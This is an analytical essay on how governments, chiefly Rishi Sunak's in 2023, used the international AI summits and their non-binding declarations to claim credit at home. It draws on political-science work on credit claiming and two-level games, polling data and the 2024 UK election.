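# How governments use AI summits and their declarations for credit at home

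## The summits, their declarations and what governments can gain from them

The AI summits are a series of international meetings on artificial intelligence that began in November 2023, when the British government brought ministers, heads of government and technology executives to Bletchley Park, a Second World War codebreaking site. South Korea, France and India have each hosted one since, and Switzerland plans to hold the fifth in Geneva in June 2027. The series has no founding treaty, formal membership or permanent office, and each meeting has depended on a government willing to run it.

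All four summits so far have produced a declaration, which governments endorse without taking on any legal duty. The wording is correspondingly mild, with verbs that commit a government only to an opinion. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), for example, the signatories "affirm" that AI should be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible, and "welcome" earlier efforts at cooperation.

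| Dates | Host | Leader of the host government | Format | Declaration | Endorsers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | Rishi Sunak, prime minister | A ministers' day, then a session for fewer leaders and some companies | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea (Seoul), with the UK as co-host | Yoon Suk Yeol, president | An online leaders' session and a ministers' meeting | Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI | 10 countries and the EU; 27 countries and the EU for a separate ministers' statement |
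| 10–11 February 2025 | France (Paris), with India as co-chair | Emmanuel Macron, president | A conference of over 1,000 people, with a leaders' plenary | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | 58 countries, the EU and other bodies |
| 16–21 February 2026 | India (New Delhi) | Narendra Modi, prime minister | A leaders' plenary, a chief executives' round table and a large public exhibition | New Delhi Declaration | 88 countries and international organisations |
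| June 2027 (planned) | Switzerland (Geneva) | A seven-member Federal Council whose presidency rotates yearly | | | |

The last column is a poor measure of growing agreement, because a longer list of names may only mean that the host asked more governments, or asked them to endorse something easier. Britain invited 27 countries and the EU to Bletchley Park. With Britain itself, that makes the "28 countries and the European Union" in the Reuters report *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* (James and Suleiman, 2023). France and India invited many more governments.

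Governments volunteer to host AI summits even though hosting takes money, staff and a leader's time. They do so partly because many regard frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) as both a danger and an economic opportunity. A host also gets pictures of its leader among other leaders, a chance to present the country as a place to build AI, and an occasion to announce funding, institutions and company promises, all of which it can use at home.

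### What a host controls

The host of a summit has unusually wide powers because nobody wrote them down. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, found that hosts had set the agenda and decided the guest list, and that each summit's main focus had largely followed the host country's national priorities. The memo's 30 authors wrote it before the Paris meeting and drew on a workshop with organisers of the earlier summits. Some of them work at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that attended the Bletchley summit. Because they know the process closely and want the series to last, the weaknesses they admit are better evidence than their praise.

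The summits' names show that the host controls the agenda. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit", France an "AI Action Summit" and India an "AI Impact Summit".

A host can invite a country to only part of a summit, which lets it get a rival power's signature and still meet separately with allies. At Bletchley Park, China endorsed the declaration on the first day. A smaller group met on the second day, and the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of what that group had agreed, lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies, but not China.

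The host also leads the drafting of both the declaration and the official account of the meeting. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), published on the closing day, calls the Bletchley Declaration "a landmark agreement". Other governments can refuse to endorse a declaration, but they have no say over how the chair describes it.

Hosts have evidently chosen summit dates to suit their own calendars, since the gaps between summits have been about six, nine and twelve months, and the gap before Geneva will be about sixteen. The host also decides when to release the declaration. Britain published its declaration on the first day of a two-day meeting, which left the second day free for other news. By holding the summit at Bletchley Park, Britain also drew attention to its part in the history of computing.

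Velasco and colleagues call the process for choosing hosts ad hoc. The G7, the club of large rich democracies, rotates its presidency in a fixed order, and countries bid to hold the UN climate conferences. The AI summits have used neither system. Hosting has instead tended to pass between willing governments. Britain co-hosted the Seoul meeting after holding its own, and India co-chaired in Paris before the French presidency named it as the next host. Velasco and colleagues propose bidding and regional rotation instead. Under the present arrangement, a government that badly wants to host, whatever its reasons, has a good chance of doing so.

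### Claiming credit

Much of what a host does with these powers is what political scientists call credit claiming. David Mayhew's *Congress* (1974), a study of how the wish for re-election shapes the behaviour of American legislators, defined this as acting so that a relevant audience believes one is personally responsible for making the government do something that audience finds desirable. Because the definition rests on what the audience believes, a legislator may get credit for a dam he had nothing to do with building.

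Mayhew distinguished credit claiming from two other activities, advertising and position taking. Advertising spreads a politician's name in a favourable light with little or no content about issues. Position taking is the public statement of a judgement, and the politician only has to say something pleasing, not make anything happen. At a summit, a leader's photograph with famous guests is advertising, a new institute or investment is material for credit claiming, and a signature on a non-binding declaration is, for most signatories, position taking.

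Mayhew's own account makes the idea harder to apply to AI summits. He thought credit claiming worked best for benefits that are small, local and apparently handed out one at a time. On large matters a claim is hard to believe, partly because many politicians contributed to the result and partly because voters can't easily check it. A claim to have made AI safer has much the same problem as a claim to have curbed inflation. A head of government hosting a summit has less trouble with rival claimants, since a country has one leader and each summit has one main host, but voters still can't easily check the claim. That may explain why hosts like discrete, countable results, such as a named institute or a data centre with a stated price, which are the closest equivalents in AI policy to a local project like a dam.

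Much earlier research had assumed that voters reward a representative according to the money spent in the district. Grimmer, Messing and Westwood (2012), in *How Words and Money Cultivate a Personal Vote*, doubted that voters have the information or the motivation to do this. They combined observational evidence on what legislators claim with experiments that varied how many messages about spending people read from a representative and how much money the messages claimed. Messages that claimed credit built more support than other non-partisan messages did, and support depended more on the number of messages than on the amount claimed.

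These experiments studied US legislators and spending in their districts, so the finding may not apply to prime ministers and summits. If it did, governments would gain more credit from a series of modest announcements than from one enormous figure. The French and Indian governments each announced an enormous figure, but a large total can also generate many separate news stories, and it may not have been aimed at voters.

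Another obstacle is that voters may never hear a claim. *Credit Claiming and Accountability for Legislative Effectiveness* (Simas, Kistner and colleagues, 2025) examines why effective American lawmakers do no better in general elections than ineffective ones. The evidence pointed to lack of exposure rather than disbelief, since people respond well to the credit claims they see but see few of them. Summits have a clear advantage over press releases here, because foreign leaders and well-known executives attract news coverage.

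### Bargaining abroad and at home

Mayhew's legislators face one audience, their own constituents, but a leader at a summit must also deal with foreign governments. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes this as a two-level game. The leader bargains with other governments, but any deal also needs the acceptance of parties, ministries, interest groups and voters at home. Putnam called the set of deals they would accept a "win-set". Countries can reach an agreement only where their win-sets overlap, and even then a leader who dislikes the deal can refuse it.

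Putnam's main example is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of its national product, the United States to lift controls on domestic oil prices, and Japan to aim for 7 per cent growth. The governments carried out nearly all of these commitments. Putnam argues that they did so because a faction in each country already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding but was too weak to get it through alone. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, privately favoured the stimulus but acted reluctant to the end and "let himself be pushed". A disgruntled official in Japan's finance ministry said the result there was 70 per cent foreign pressure and 30 per cent internal politics. Putnam concedes that it is hard to prove what would have happened without the summit, but he thinks the policies would very probably not have come on the same scale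 or at the same time.

Domestic self-interest can make a summit produce more, but Putnam saw that it can also have the opposite effect. He described summits that put publicity ahead of substance and seem meant to give leaders the benefits at home of having negotiated, while avoiding any agreement that would require them to give something up. In a footnote, he added that leaders sometimes gain by loudly rejecting a deal.

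Putnam's theory fits the AI summits only loosely. Their declarations need no ratification, so opponents at home have little to block, and nobody at Bletchley Park or Paris traded anything as costly as a fiscal stimulus. His account of why leaders pursue international agreements applies best. A leader may want the popularity that comes with an international success, or help in pushing through a policy that colleagues at home are resisting. A leader may also believe that an agreement is in the national interest, which is how Putnam explains Jimmy Carter's efforts for the Panama Canal Treaty. When these motives conflict, he expects domestic political considerations to prevail, since the leader's job usually depends on them.

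### Who is supposed to be impressed

"Credit at home" can mean credit with several quite different groups, and the same announcement rarely suits them all.

Voters are the obvious audience for a government's claims of credit, and probably the hardest to reach on a subject as remote as the testing of AI models. Mayhew noted that claims about larger and more technical matters work better with small audiences that have the resources to find out who did what and something to give in return.

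Investors and technology companies are one such audience. They want to know about electricity, permits, computing power and regulation, and a host can use a summit to tell them that the country welcomes investment. They are also better able than the general public to discount a total made up of old plans and vague intentions.

Other governments judge a summit's host by who attends, how senior they are, and who signs the declaration. The standing a host gains this way also matters at home, because its leader can use it to show domestic opponents that foreigners take the country seriously.

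The last audience is the people who will look back on a leader's time in office. A leader who is heading for defeat, or who cannot stand again, has little to gain from voters and may care most about how they will be remembered. This motive is also the hardest to establish from outside, because a prime minister who wants to be remembered for acting early on a danger will do many of the same things as one who is sincerely worried about it.

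### Two claims about the effect

There is little dispute that hosts seek credit, but there are two main positions on how this affects the summits.

The hollowing-out claim is that seeking credit at home displaces or dilutes a summit's substance. A host picks topics that are popular at home, which may have little to do with the hardest problems of AI. It widens the guest list for prestige, and the text then has to suit everyone. Officials spend the months of preparation gathering announcements instead of following up the last summit's promises, and the next host changes the subject again. Velasco and colleagues lend this claim some support. They warn that a single host who sets the agenda with little input from others may serve only its own national interests, and that existing work can suffer if a new host does not prioritise it.

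The political-will claim, by contrast, is that the summits would not have happened without leaders who wanted something from them, and so there would have been no attention from heads of government, no deadline and little money. According to the same memo, a prominent host raises a summit's prestige, and the officials who negotiate on leaders' behalf can use that visibility to get commitments from participants. A fixed date also helps. At Seoul, governments got AI companies to promise to present their plans for managing risk by the Paris meeting. The memo also raises the concern that a more standardised series would lose the high-level engagement that comes from letting hosts fit the summit to their own agenda.

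Both claims could be true of the same summit, and both can explain a good deal after the fact, so it helps to fix in advance what would count as evidence. Four questions do most of the work:

1. What did the host want at home? Speeches, budgets, election dates and the host's existing AI policy are better guides than the stated theme of the summit.
2. Did the agenda move towards it? If the host's wishes and the earlier agenda already coincided, there was nothing to displace. A shift from one summit to the next that matches the new host's domestic programme favours the hollowing-out claim, unless events in AI had changed enough to explain it.
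3. Did the summit create anything that would not otherwise have existed by that date? This is Putnam's problem of proof again. An investment that a company had already decided on fails the test. An institution that officials set up in a hurry because leaders were about to arrive may pass it, even if some version would have come along a few years later.
4. Did it outlast the host's interest? The clearest case is a change of government, when a successor who gets none of the original credit has to decide whether to go on paying.

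## Britain 2023: how Sunak's government used the Bletchley Park summit

Rishi Sunak became prime minister in October 2022, the third Conservative to hold the office that year. His five priorities at the start of 2023 were inflation, economic growth, public debt, the health service and the small boats crossing the Channel, and did not include AI. By the autumn his party was about 18 points behind in the polls. In *After the AI summit, Rishi Sunak has a potential legacy to cite*, Self (2023) thought it understandable for a prime minister in that position to look past the next election, and saw the summit as the foundation of a legacy project.

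Britain had left the European Union in 2020, and its government was looking for subjects on which it could still lead. It announced the summit on 7 June 2023, while Sunak was in Washington to meet President Joe Biden. The UK Government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, cited the experts who had warned a week earlier that AI might endanger humanity, but much of it was about Britain. Officials wrote that the country ranked third in AI behind the United States and China, that its AI sector employed 50,000 people, and that leaving the EU allowed it to act more quickly. They also announced that Palantir, an American data-analysis company, would put its European headquarters for AI development in Britain.

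Biden told reporters that he was looking to Britain to help lead the way. Grey (2023), who writes a blog about Brexit, thought the words "to help" made this less than a full endorsement. He also quoted the columnist Rafael Behr, who argued that Brexit had made a British prime minister less useful to Washington because he had no leverage in Brussels. According to The Week's *Rishi Sunak's gambit*, Sunak "bristled" when asked whether a "midsize country" was the right one to referee AI.

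Five days after the announcement, in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), Sunak connected the summit to his own programme. He told an audience from the technology industry that growing the economy was one of his five priorities and that more innovation meant more growth. He said the best reason for them to choose Britain was leadership, because they could trust his government, and him as prime minister, to understand what they were trying to do. He compared the summit with the UN climate conferences and said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. That was an odd ambition for a government whose March white paper had put off legislating on AI, and he did not repeat it in either of his main summit speeches that autumn.

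### From the choice of venue to the interview with Musk

On 24 August the government named Bletchley Park as the venue. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, explained the choice frankly in the UK Government's *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November*, saying that the site, as a "backdrop", would "reaffirm our historic leadership" in overseeing new technologies. The release also has the most explicit link to Sunak's own agenda. Officials wrote that AI directly supported one of his five priorities by contributing £3.7 billion to the economy, a figure they had already used in June.

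They also repeated that Britain had invested more in AI safety research than any other nation, based on £100 million for a government taskforce. The figure appears in both press releases and in Sunak's speeches of June and October. On 7 June officials described the taskforce's job as helping to build and adopt safe AI. By 12 June Sunak was counting the whole sum as money for AI safety.

Sunak gave his main pre-summit speech on 26 October at the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences. The White House confirmed only that day that Vice President Kamala Harris would attend the summit, and the leaders of the United States, Canada, Germany and France did not go. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Sunak said he would have preferred to give an easy speech about opportunities but that the right one had to address people's fears. He listed the risks of terrorism, biological weapons, cyberattacks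 and, as an unlikely extreme, humanity losing control of AI, then told people not to lose sleep over the last. He promised the world's first AI safety institute and said he would propose an expert panel inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science.

Sunak addressed the speech to voters at least as much as to governments. He asked his listeners to trust him to make "the right long-term decisions" for them and their children. He spoke in front of the Conservative Party's slogan, "Long-term decisions for a brighter future", which is visible in the photograph above Gill's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* (2023), an article for the Institute for Government, a think tank.

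In the speech, Sunak also announced £100 million for using AI against diseases such as dementia and cancer. A note in the UK Government's *New £100 million fund to capitalise on AI's game-changing potential* made the announcement subject to a full business case, so officials still had to justify the spending. Five days later, on the eve of the summit, the government announced a £118 million package for AI skills. It had already announced £117 million of this for 12 university centres to train doctoral students, as it acknowledged in *Britain to be made AI match-fit with £118 million skills package*. The main additions were the names of the centres, a new visa scheme and £1 million to help researchers move to Britain.

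In the same week, the government named 64 hospital trusts that would benefit from £21 million of AI tools for reading chest scans. It offered up to £2 million to Oak National Academy, which produces lesson materials, to test AI that might save teachers time. *Data Policy Digest*, a newsletter from Connected by Data, also lists new supercomputers in Bristol and Cambridge and a chatbot to help people pay taxes and find their pensions.

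A scanning tool at the local hospital is close to Mayhew's dam as something to claim credit for, and naming 64 trusts turns one national programme into 64 local stories. The run of modest items also fits Grimmer and colleagues' finding on frequent small claims.

A week after the summit, Emran Mian, the senior official in charge of digital technologies, gave MPs another reason in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He said the benefits of AI risked getting lost in the conversation about safety, and the government had used the run-up to the summit to show some of them. He may well have been right, but showing those benefits would also have suited a government that wanted good news in the papers.

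The summit opened on Wednesday 1 November with round tables on different kinds of risk. Staff from the taskforce that was becoming the safety institute began each one with a presentation. In one, they showed a model giving less ambitious advice when a question contained hints that the person asking was working class. Mian admitted to the committee that much of this work had not been peer reviewed, but he called the summit a test and a milestone for the team, which had wanted early findings ready to present. The summit date gave government scientists a deadline they would not otherwise have had, which is modest evidence for the political-will claim.

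On the second day, Donelan chaired a session for ministers from all 28 countries while Sunak chaired one for allied governments and AI companies. Sunak's session had the famous guests and produced the more newsworthy result, an agreement that companies would let governments test new models for the most extreme risks before release.

In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak closed the event by claiming four achievements: the declaration, an international report on the science of AI led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the testing agreement, and a promise of further summits in South Korea and France. He said that together they would "tip the balance in favour of humanity". The Associated Press used part of that phrase in the headline of its report, Kinnard's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* (2023). Much of the speech was in the first person.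 Sunak said of the dangers, "That is why I called this Summit", and he credited the testing agreement to a decision "that I have taken", along with Harris, to set up safety institutes.

Matt Clifford, a technology investor and one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, appeared before the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee with Mian. He said the companies could in theory "renege and walk away" from the testing agreement the next day.

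That evening Sunak interviewed Elon Musk for X, the social network Musk owns. The New Statesman reported that Downing Street had prepared a graphic with the X logo on the door of No 10 and asked for it to be sent to journalists. The same day, just as Sunak began his closing remarks, Musk posted a cartoon that appeared to criticise the summit, according to a report carried by Newswav.

Gill described the conversation in a second article, *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*. Sunak asked for Musk's predictions, did not challenge his claims that work would become optional and that AI would replace human friendship, and sought his approval for inviting China. Gill thought this might seem to someone outside the technology world to devalue the office of prime minister. The Independent's column *Sunak risked looking like a doofus*, reprinted by Gulf Today (2023), also mocked Sunak for saying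 that the British should be readier to give up "the security of a regular pay cheque" and be comfortable with failure. Investors may have liked that line, but it is unclear how worried employees would have taken it.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology spent £27.7 million on the summit in the 2023–24 financial year, according to its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. The figure covers only that department. Mian told MPs that the safety institute had £100 million for that financial year and the next, so the two-day summit cost more than half of the institute's average yearly budget.

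### The row over inviting China

The invitation to China caused Sunak more trouble in his own party than anything else about the summit. James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, confirmed it in September, during a row over alleged Chinese spying in the House of Commons. HuffPost UK reported his argument that Britain could not protect the public from the risks of AI if it excluded one of the leading AI nations. The former Conservative leader Iain Duncan Smith had already told the Daily Mail that engaging with China "only makes us look weak".

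On the day of the Royal Society speech, Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to ask him to reconsider inviting China. In the letter, which HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit* quotes at length, she argued that China saw AI as a means of state control and that no reasonable person expected it to abide by anything agreed at the summit. Forrest and Devlin (2023), in *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China*, noted that this was the second time in a month that a former Conservative prime minister had attacked him. Duncan Smith said the government's stance "smells of appeasement". But Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who had pushed for a tougher policy on China, called the invitation broadly good news because he did not want to shut China out of the conversation before it had begun.

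Sunak answered that there could be no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. His invitation to China had started a dispute with part of his own party, and he conceded that he could not be certain China would come.

The two-day format limited the damage, since China had no seat in Sunak's session with allies and companies. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the organisers had decided this early and not because of any disagreement with China. He said Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China and Western ones did not serve customers inside it, so it made sense to discuss intrusive testing only with countries that already cooperated on security. His explanation is plausible, but the arrangement was also very convenient for Sunak, whose backbenchers were restless.

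Once China had endorsed the declaration, Sunak turned the row over its invitation to his advantage. He told the closing session that some had said he should not invite China and others that he could never get an agreement with it, and that "both were wrong." Before the summit, the trade-press article *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* had said that the invitation gave him a chance to play the mature statesman, as well as giving the hawks something to attack.

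Sunak returned to the decision in 2026 in *AI's Mythos Moment*, an episode of *Tools and Weapons*, the podcast presented by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. He said that leaving China out would probably have been "the path of least resistance", that few people would have minded, and that he had discussed the question with Biden and his senior advisers first. He said he included China because it was the other superpower developing the technology, so any later attempt to govern AI would need it.

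The record from 2023 supports the main part of this flattering story. A leader who cared only about applause at home would have had little reason to invite China, because the possible reward was uncertain and the quarrel with his party had already begun. If Sunak wanted credit, he wanted it for succeeding at something difficult, and he took a risk to get it.

### The dividing line with Labour

Sunak told the Royal Society that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and called this a point of principle. His reasons were that Britain believed in innovation and that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Hayward (2023), in *Voters don't share Rishi Sunak's easy-going approach to AI*, described a more commercial purpose, which was to attract the European headquarters of large AI companies with light regulation and government investment.

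Labour replied on the last day of the summit that it would urgently introduce binding rules requiring companies to report before training models above a certain level of capability and to carry out safety tests with independent oversight. LBC's *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023) reported that Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman, called Sunak an "inaction man" who had warned the public of dangers that "could end our way of life" and then declined to hurry. Self thought Labour had found an inconsistency, because Sunak was telling people not to be alarmed while comparing the risk with pandemics and nuclear war.

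The Conservatives and Labour disagreed less than either suggested. At his closing press conference, Sunak accepted that binding requirements would probably be necessary eventually, once testing had shown what to legislate for, while Labour wanted some of them sooner.

Conservatives also disagreed among themselves. The King's Speech on 7 November, which set out the government's bills for the coming year, contained no AI bill, although the cross-party Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had recommended a narrow one. At the committee's hearing the next day, Conservatives Tracey Crouch and Greg Clark, the committee's chair, asked some of the hardest questions. Clark asked whether the Electoral Commission had the powers it needed to deal with deepfakes, the AI-made fakes that Sunak had raised with Musk, and Mian had no answer ready.

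Hayward thought the public's caution was closer to Labour's position. If so, Sunak chose the less popular position, which is better explained by conviction, or a wish to please companies and investors, than by a desire to win votes.

### Motives: the charge of vanity, the organisers and Sunak's own account

Many commentators assumed that the summit was partly about Sunak himself. Before it began, Gill suggested that leading on AI might be Sunak's best chance of a lasting legacy, as well as a welcome distraction from more mundane problems at home. Afterwards he wondered whether Sunak was also thinking of a future job in Silicon Valley. Hardman wrote in *What has Sunak's AI summit achieved?* that the motive was national too, because being at the front of the conversation on AI was part of Britain's identity after Brexit. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, summed up the summit in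 the headline of *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit* as "Good optics, less substance".

Despite his suspicion, Gill thought people should take Sunak at his word that the subject mattered, particularly since the summit was unlikely to win many votes. That is a good argument against an electoral motive, but it does little to rule out that Sunak wanted a legacy.

Clifford gave the organisers' account to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November, two days before he left the job, and began by explaining the summit's timing. OpenAI had finished GPT-4, then the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of about $60 million. He expected OpenAI and others to release models in 2024 that had received 10 to 100 times that investment. He said more investment had so far produced more capable models, but even the developers could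 not predict what a given model would be able to do. Clifford said Sunak had seen in the summer that this was "the calm before the storm", and the summit had to take place before the new models were released.

He also admitted that the team had hoped for little at first. If MPs had asked in the summer whether the team would be happy with putting AI safety on the international agenda as the main outcome, he said, "we probably would have" been. He placed the four results that Sunak claimed at the upper end of the team's early hopes.

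Clifford was describing his own work for Sunak, who had appointed him, so his account needs some checking. The summit's date is consistent with both political and safety motives. A general election was due by January 2025, so an event in late 2023 suited a politician looking for achievements as well as it suited someone worried about the models of 2024. Almost any well-attended summit would also have met the modest aim.

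The plan for the second summit is better evidence of Sunak's motives. Clifford said the organisers had pushed to hold it after six months instead of twelve because the technology was moving so fast, and they gave it to South Korea. Sunak could expect much less credit from a meeting led by another country's president, so this choice is easier to explain by concern about the models than by a wish for credit.

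The choice of safety as the theme is harder to interpret. Clifford said that people often asked him why he, an investor, was stressing safety rather than innovation. He answered that people would adopt AI only if it was safe. Sunak had said much the same at the Royal Society, where he promised that leadership in safe AI would bring jobs and investment. Both men treated safety partly as economic policy, so a sincere concern about risk was compatible with wanting to promote Britain to technology companies.

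In 2026, Sunak told Tools and Weapons that the idea for the summit followed a meeting in the Cabinet Room with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They told him that the technology was improving at a speed that surprised even them, and that it brought risks political leaders would have to deal with during his time in office. The next day he told his staff that they had to do something. He wanted world leaders to meet on AI alone, and to include the companies because, unlike the makers of nuclear weapons, they were private. He said some people in government were nervous about arranging this in six months, and compared their reaction to that of the civil servant in the television comedy *Yes, Prime Minister* who calls a decision "brave" when he means foolish.

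According to the UK Government, the meeting took place in May 2023, so Sunak announced the summit in Washington at most five weeks later. That speed supports his account of a sudden decision, but it would also fit a prime minister who wanted something to announce on a planned visit to the White House.

The story also means the idea came from a conversation with the companies whose models governments would later test. Clifford rejected the charge of regulatory capture, in which a policy serves the firms it is meant to control. He pointed out that the summit placed the burden of testing on a few very large corporations and spared small ones.

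Sunak now recalls the summit with a slightly different emphasis. In November 2023 he put the declaration first among his four achievements. On the podcast he called the testing of models by governments the most important agreement, and said it had stood the test of time. By then he was advising Microsoft and Anthropic, which gave him a professional interest in the subject. These jobs do not show what he wanted in 2023, but they are a reason to treat his recollection with caution.

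Sunak was less satisfied in his other interview that year. He told Elliott (2026), in *Rishi Sunak On AI*, that he wished he had done more on AI as prime minister and had "spoken to the country more" about the change that was coming. He said that a prime minister can have only a handful of personal priorities that the whole government and country know about, and that AI ought to be one of them. In 2023 he had five, and his press officers had to present AI as part of the one on economic growth.

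## Britain after Bletchley: voters, the 2024 election and what outlasted Sunak

Most people in Britain approved of hosting the summit, but there is little sign that it improved their opinion of Sunak. PoliticsHome's *Public Supports AI Safety Summit*, published in the week of the meeting, reported a Savanta poll of 2,060 people across the UK. In the poll, 76 per cent thought it important for the UK to host the event, and 15 per cent did not. Only 38 per cent trusted the government to develop policies to limit the risks of AI, while 51 per cent did not.

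People in this poll called most things important, so the 76 per cent is less impressive than it looks. Savanta also asked about the attendance of seven large economies, and 63 per cent called even Brazil's attendance important. For China the figure was 73 per cent, with only 14 per cent saying its attendance was not important, so the Conservatives who attacked Sunak for inviting it did not speak for much of the public.

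YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, from the same week, has a much lower figure for confidence in government. Just 14 per cent believed that current and future British governments could regulate AI effectively, and Conservative voters were hardly more hopeful, at 17 per cent. The gap between the two polls may come from the wording, since Savanta asked about trust and YouGov about ability. More importantly for Sunak, YouGov's results were almost the same as in May, the month before he announced the summit, so five months of speeches and press releases had apparently not changed public opinion.

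The summit's theme was also not what most people first thought of when asked about AI. In a YouGov poll, 18 per cent said the risk to humanity's survival came to mind first, while 50 per cent chose the effects on everyday life, such as jobs. Hayward cited a Survation poll in which 71 per cent wanted technology companies to put quality and safety first, even if that took longer, and 12 per cent preferred rapid innovation, even if it involved risks. Few people will choose rapid innovation when the question links it to risk. Hayward expected the cost of living to dominate the following year's politics in any case.

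### Sunak's ratings before and after the summit

Any benefit to Sunak should be easiest to see in his personal ratings. Ipsos (2023) began its monthly survey on the day the summit opened. *Voters don't expect PM to make it to the next election* (Underwood, 2023) gives ratings from the polling company WeThink for mid-November, and *Majority of Britons hold unfavourable opinion of Rishi Sunak* (Ipsos, 2023) reports results from a separate Ipsos online series for late November. *UK Prime Minister Sunak's favourability hits all-time low* (Reuters) summarises a YouGov survey from December.

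| Pollster | Dates (2023) | Sample | Question about Sunak | Result | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, monthly survey | 1–8 November | 1,001 British adults | "satisfied or dissatisfied with the way Rishi Sunak is doing his job" | 21% satisfied, 66% dissatisfied | |
| WeThink, in Underwood | 16–17 November | 1,150 people | Approve, disapprove or neither | 25% approve, 49% disapprove | Net rating down 5 points since the previous poll |
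| Ipsos, online series | 24–27 November | 1,066 British adults | "To what extent, if at all", they had a favourable or unfavourable opinion | 24% favourable, 52% unfavourable | Up 2 and up 1 since October |
| YouGov, in Reuters | 11–12 December | Reuters gave none | Favourable or unfavourable opinion | 21% favourable, 70% unfavourable | Net rating down 10 points since late November |

The online Ipsos series gives the cleanest comparison because the company asked the same question before and after the summit. Its figures imply that in October 22 per cent viewed Sunak favourably and 51 per cent unfavourably, a net rating of −29, which rose to −28 after the summit. With samples of about 1,000, a percentage of this size has to move by nearly four points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Keir Starmer, the Labour leader, and the Conservative Party also gained two points each over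 the same weeks, and Labour gained three.

None of these series can isolate the summit's effect. Between the two Ipsos surveys, there was a King's Speech and an autumn budget statement with a tax cut. Sunak also sacked his home secretary and brought David Cameron back as foreign secretary, and the Supreme Court ruled his plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda unlawful. If the summit had gained him three points and the Rwanda ruling had lost him three, the polls would have shown no change. WeThink's survey came at the end of the week of the reshuffle and the ruling. It found that Labour's lead had shrunk by four points but Sunak's approval had fallen.

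The four surveys also shouldn't be read as a single decline, because their questions differed. A voter could like Sunak and still be dissatisfied with how he did his job, and WeThink offered a "neither" option, which kept some respondents out of both the positive and negative totals. To measure the summit's effect, a pollster would have had to show news of it to a random half of the respondents and compare their answers with the rest, much as Grimmer and colleagues did with legislators' messages about spending.

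The ratings do make a large and lasting gain unlikely, and they suggest why Sunak was badly placed to claim credit for anything. Mayhew's kind of credit depends on being believed, and in WeThink's poll 52 per cent disagreed that Sunak delivered on his promises, while 19 per cent agreed. Keiran Pedley of Ipsos attributed the decline in Sunak's ratings over 2023 to the cost of living, the health service and immigration. In Ipsos's other November survey, 78 per cent thought public services had got worse in the past five years, a complaint that a summit about future AI models did not address.

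### AI safety in the 2024 manifesto and campaign

Sunak called the general election on 22 May 2024, the second day of the Seoul summit that his government was co-hosting. The Conservatives hardly tried to present him as the man who had started an international process, though by then they could have. *The Conservative and Unionist Party Manifesto 2024* (2024) covers AI safety on page 9, just after the space industry. The party compared AI with the steam engine and electricity, then wrote that the UK was "well positioned to spearhead this transformation" and "is already leading global work on AI safety". It also promised to continue investing over £1.5 billion in large computing clusters, partly to support research into AI's "safe and responsible use".

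The passage doesn't mention Bletchley Park or the AI Safety Institute, and it doesn't credit Sunak. In his signed foreword, Sunak asks people to choose lower immigration, lower taxes and protected pensions, and doesn't mention AI. The page of main pledges includes potholes but not AI. These omissions are probably better evidence than the opinion polls, because a party about 20 points behind had every reason to use anything that might win votes, and its strategists evidently did not think the summit would.

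Tucker (2024), in *If you care about AI, this is who you should vote for*, compared the parties' manifestos and found pledges on AI in nearly all of them, though it had been almost absent in 2019. He noted that the Conservatives combined the lightest approach to innovation with a claim to lead on safety, while Labour promised to regulate the companies with the most powerful models. Tucker studies AI policy and wanted people to vote on it, but he accepted that few would.

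The campaign was mostly about subjects other than AI. The fact-checking charity Full Fact used software to monitor nearly 700 hours of broadcasting over one week. Its *What politicians HAVEN’T talked about during the election campaign* (2024) counted 6,574 mentions of tax, 2,292 of the health service and 1,761 of immigration. Its examples of neglected subjects were climate change, housing and crime, and it gave no figure for AI. In *Special Election Webinar*, a piece for a company that trains civil servants, Yardley found it surprising that AI had received so little media attention. Thomas's Spectator column *AI will change everything* compared the silence about AI to holding an election without mentioning a coming war.

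Some commentators had called 2024 "the AI election" because they worried about AI-generated misinformation and highly targeted advertising, as Margetts (2024) explains in *The AI election that wasn't*. Little of this happened, and only about 6 per cent of people in one survey recalled seeing a political deepfake. When AI did come up, it was usually as a possible threat to the vote, which gave Sunak little to claim credit for.

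### The institute and the scientific report under Labour

Labour won the election on 4 July with a large majority. Peter Kyle, who had called Sunak an "inaction man" on AI, became the minister responsible for Sunak's institute. He kept it, even though his party would get none of the credit for founding it.

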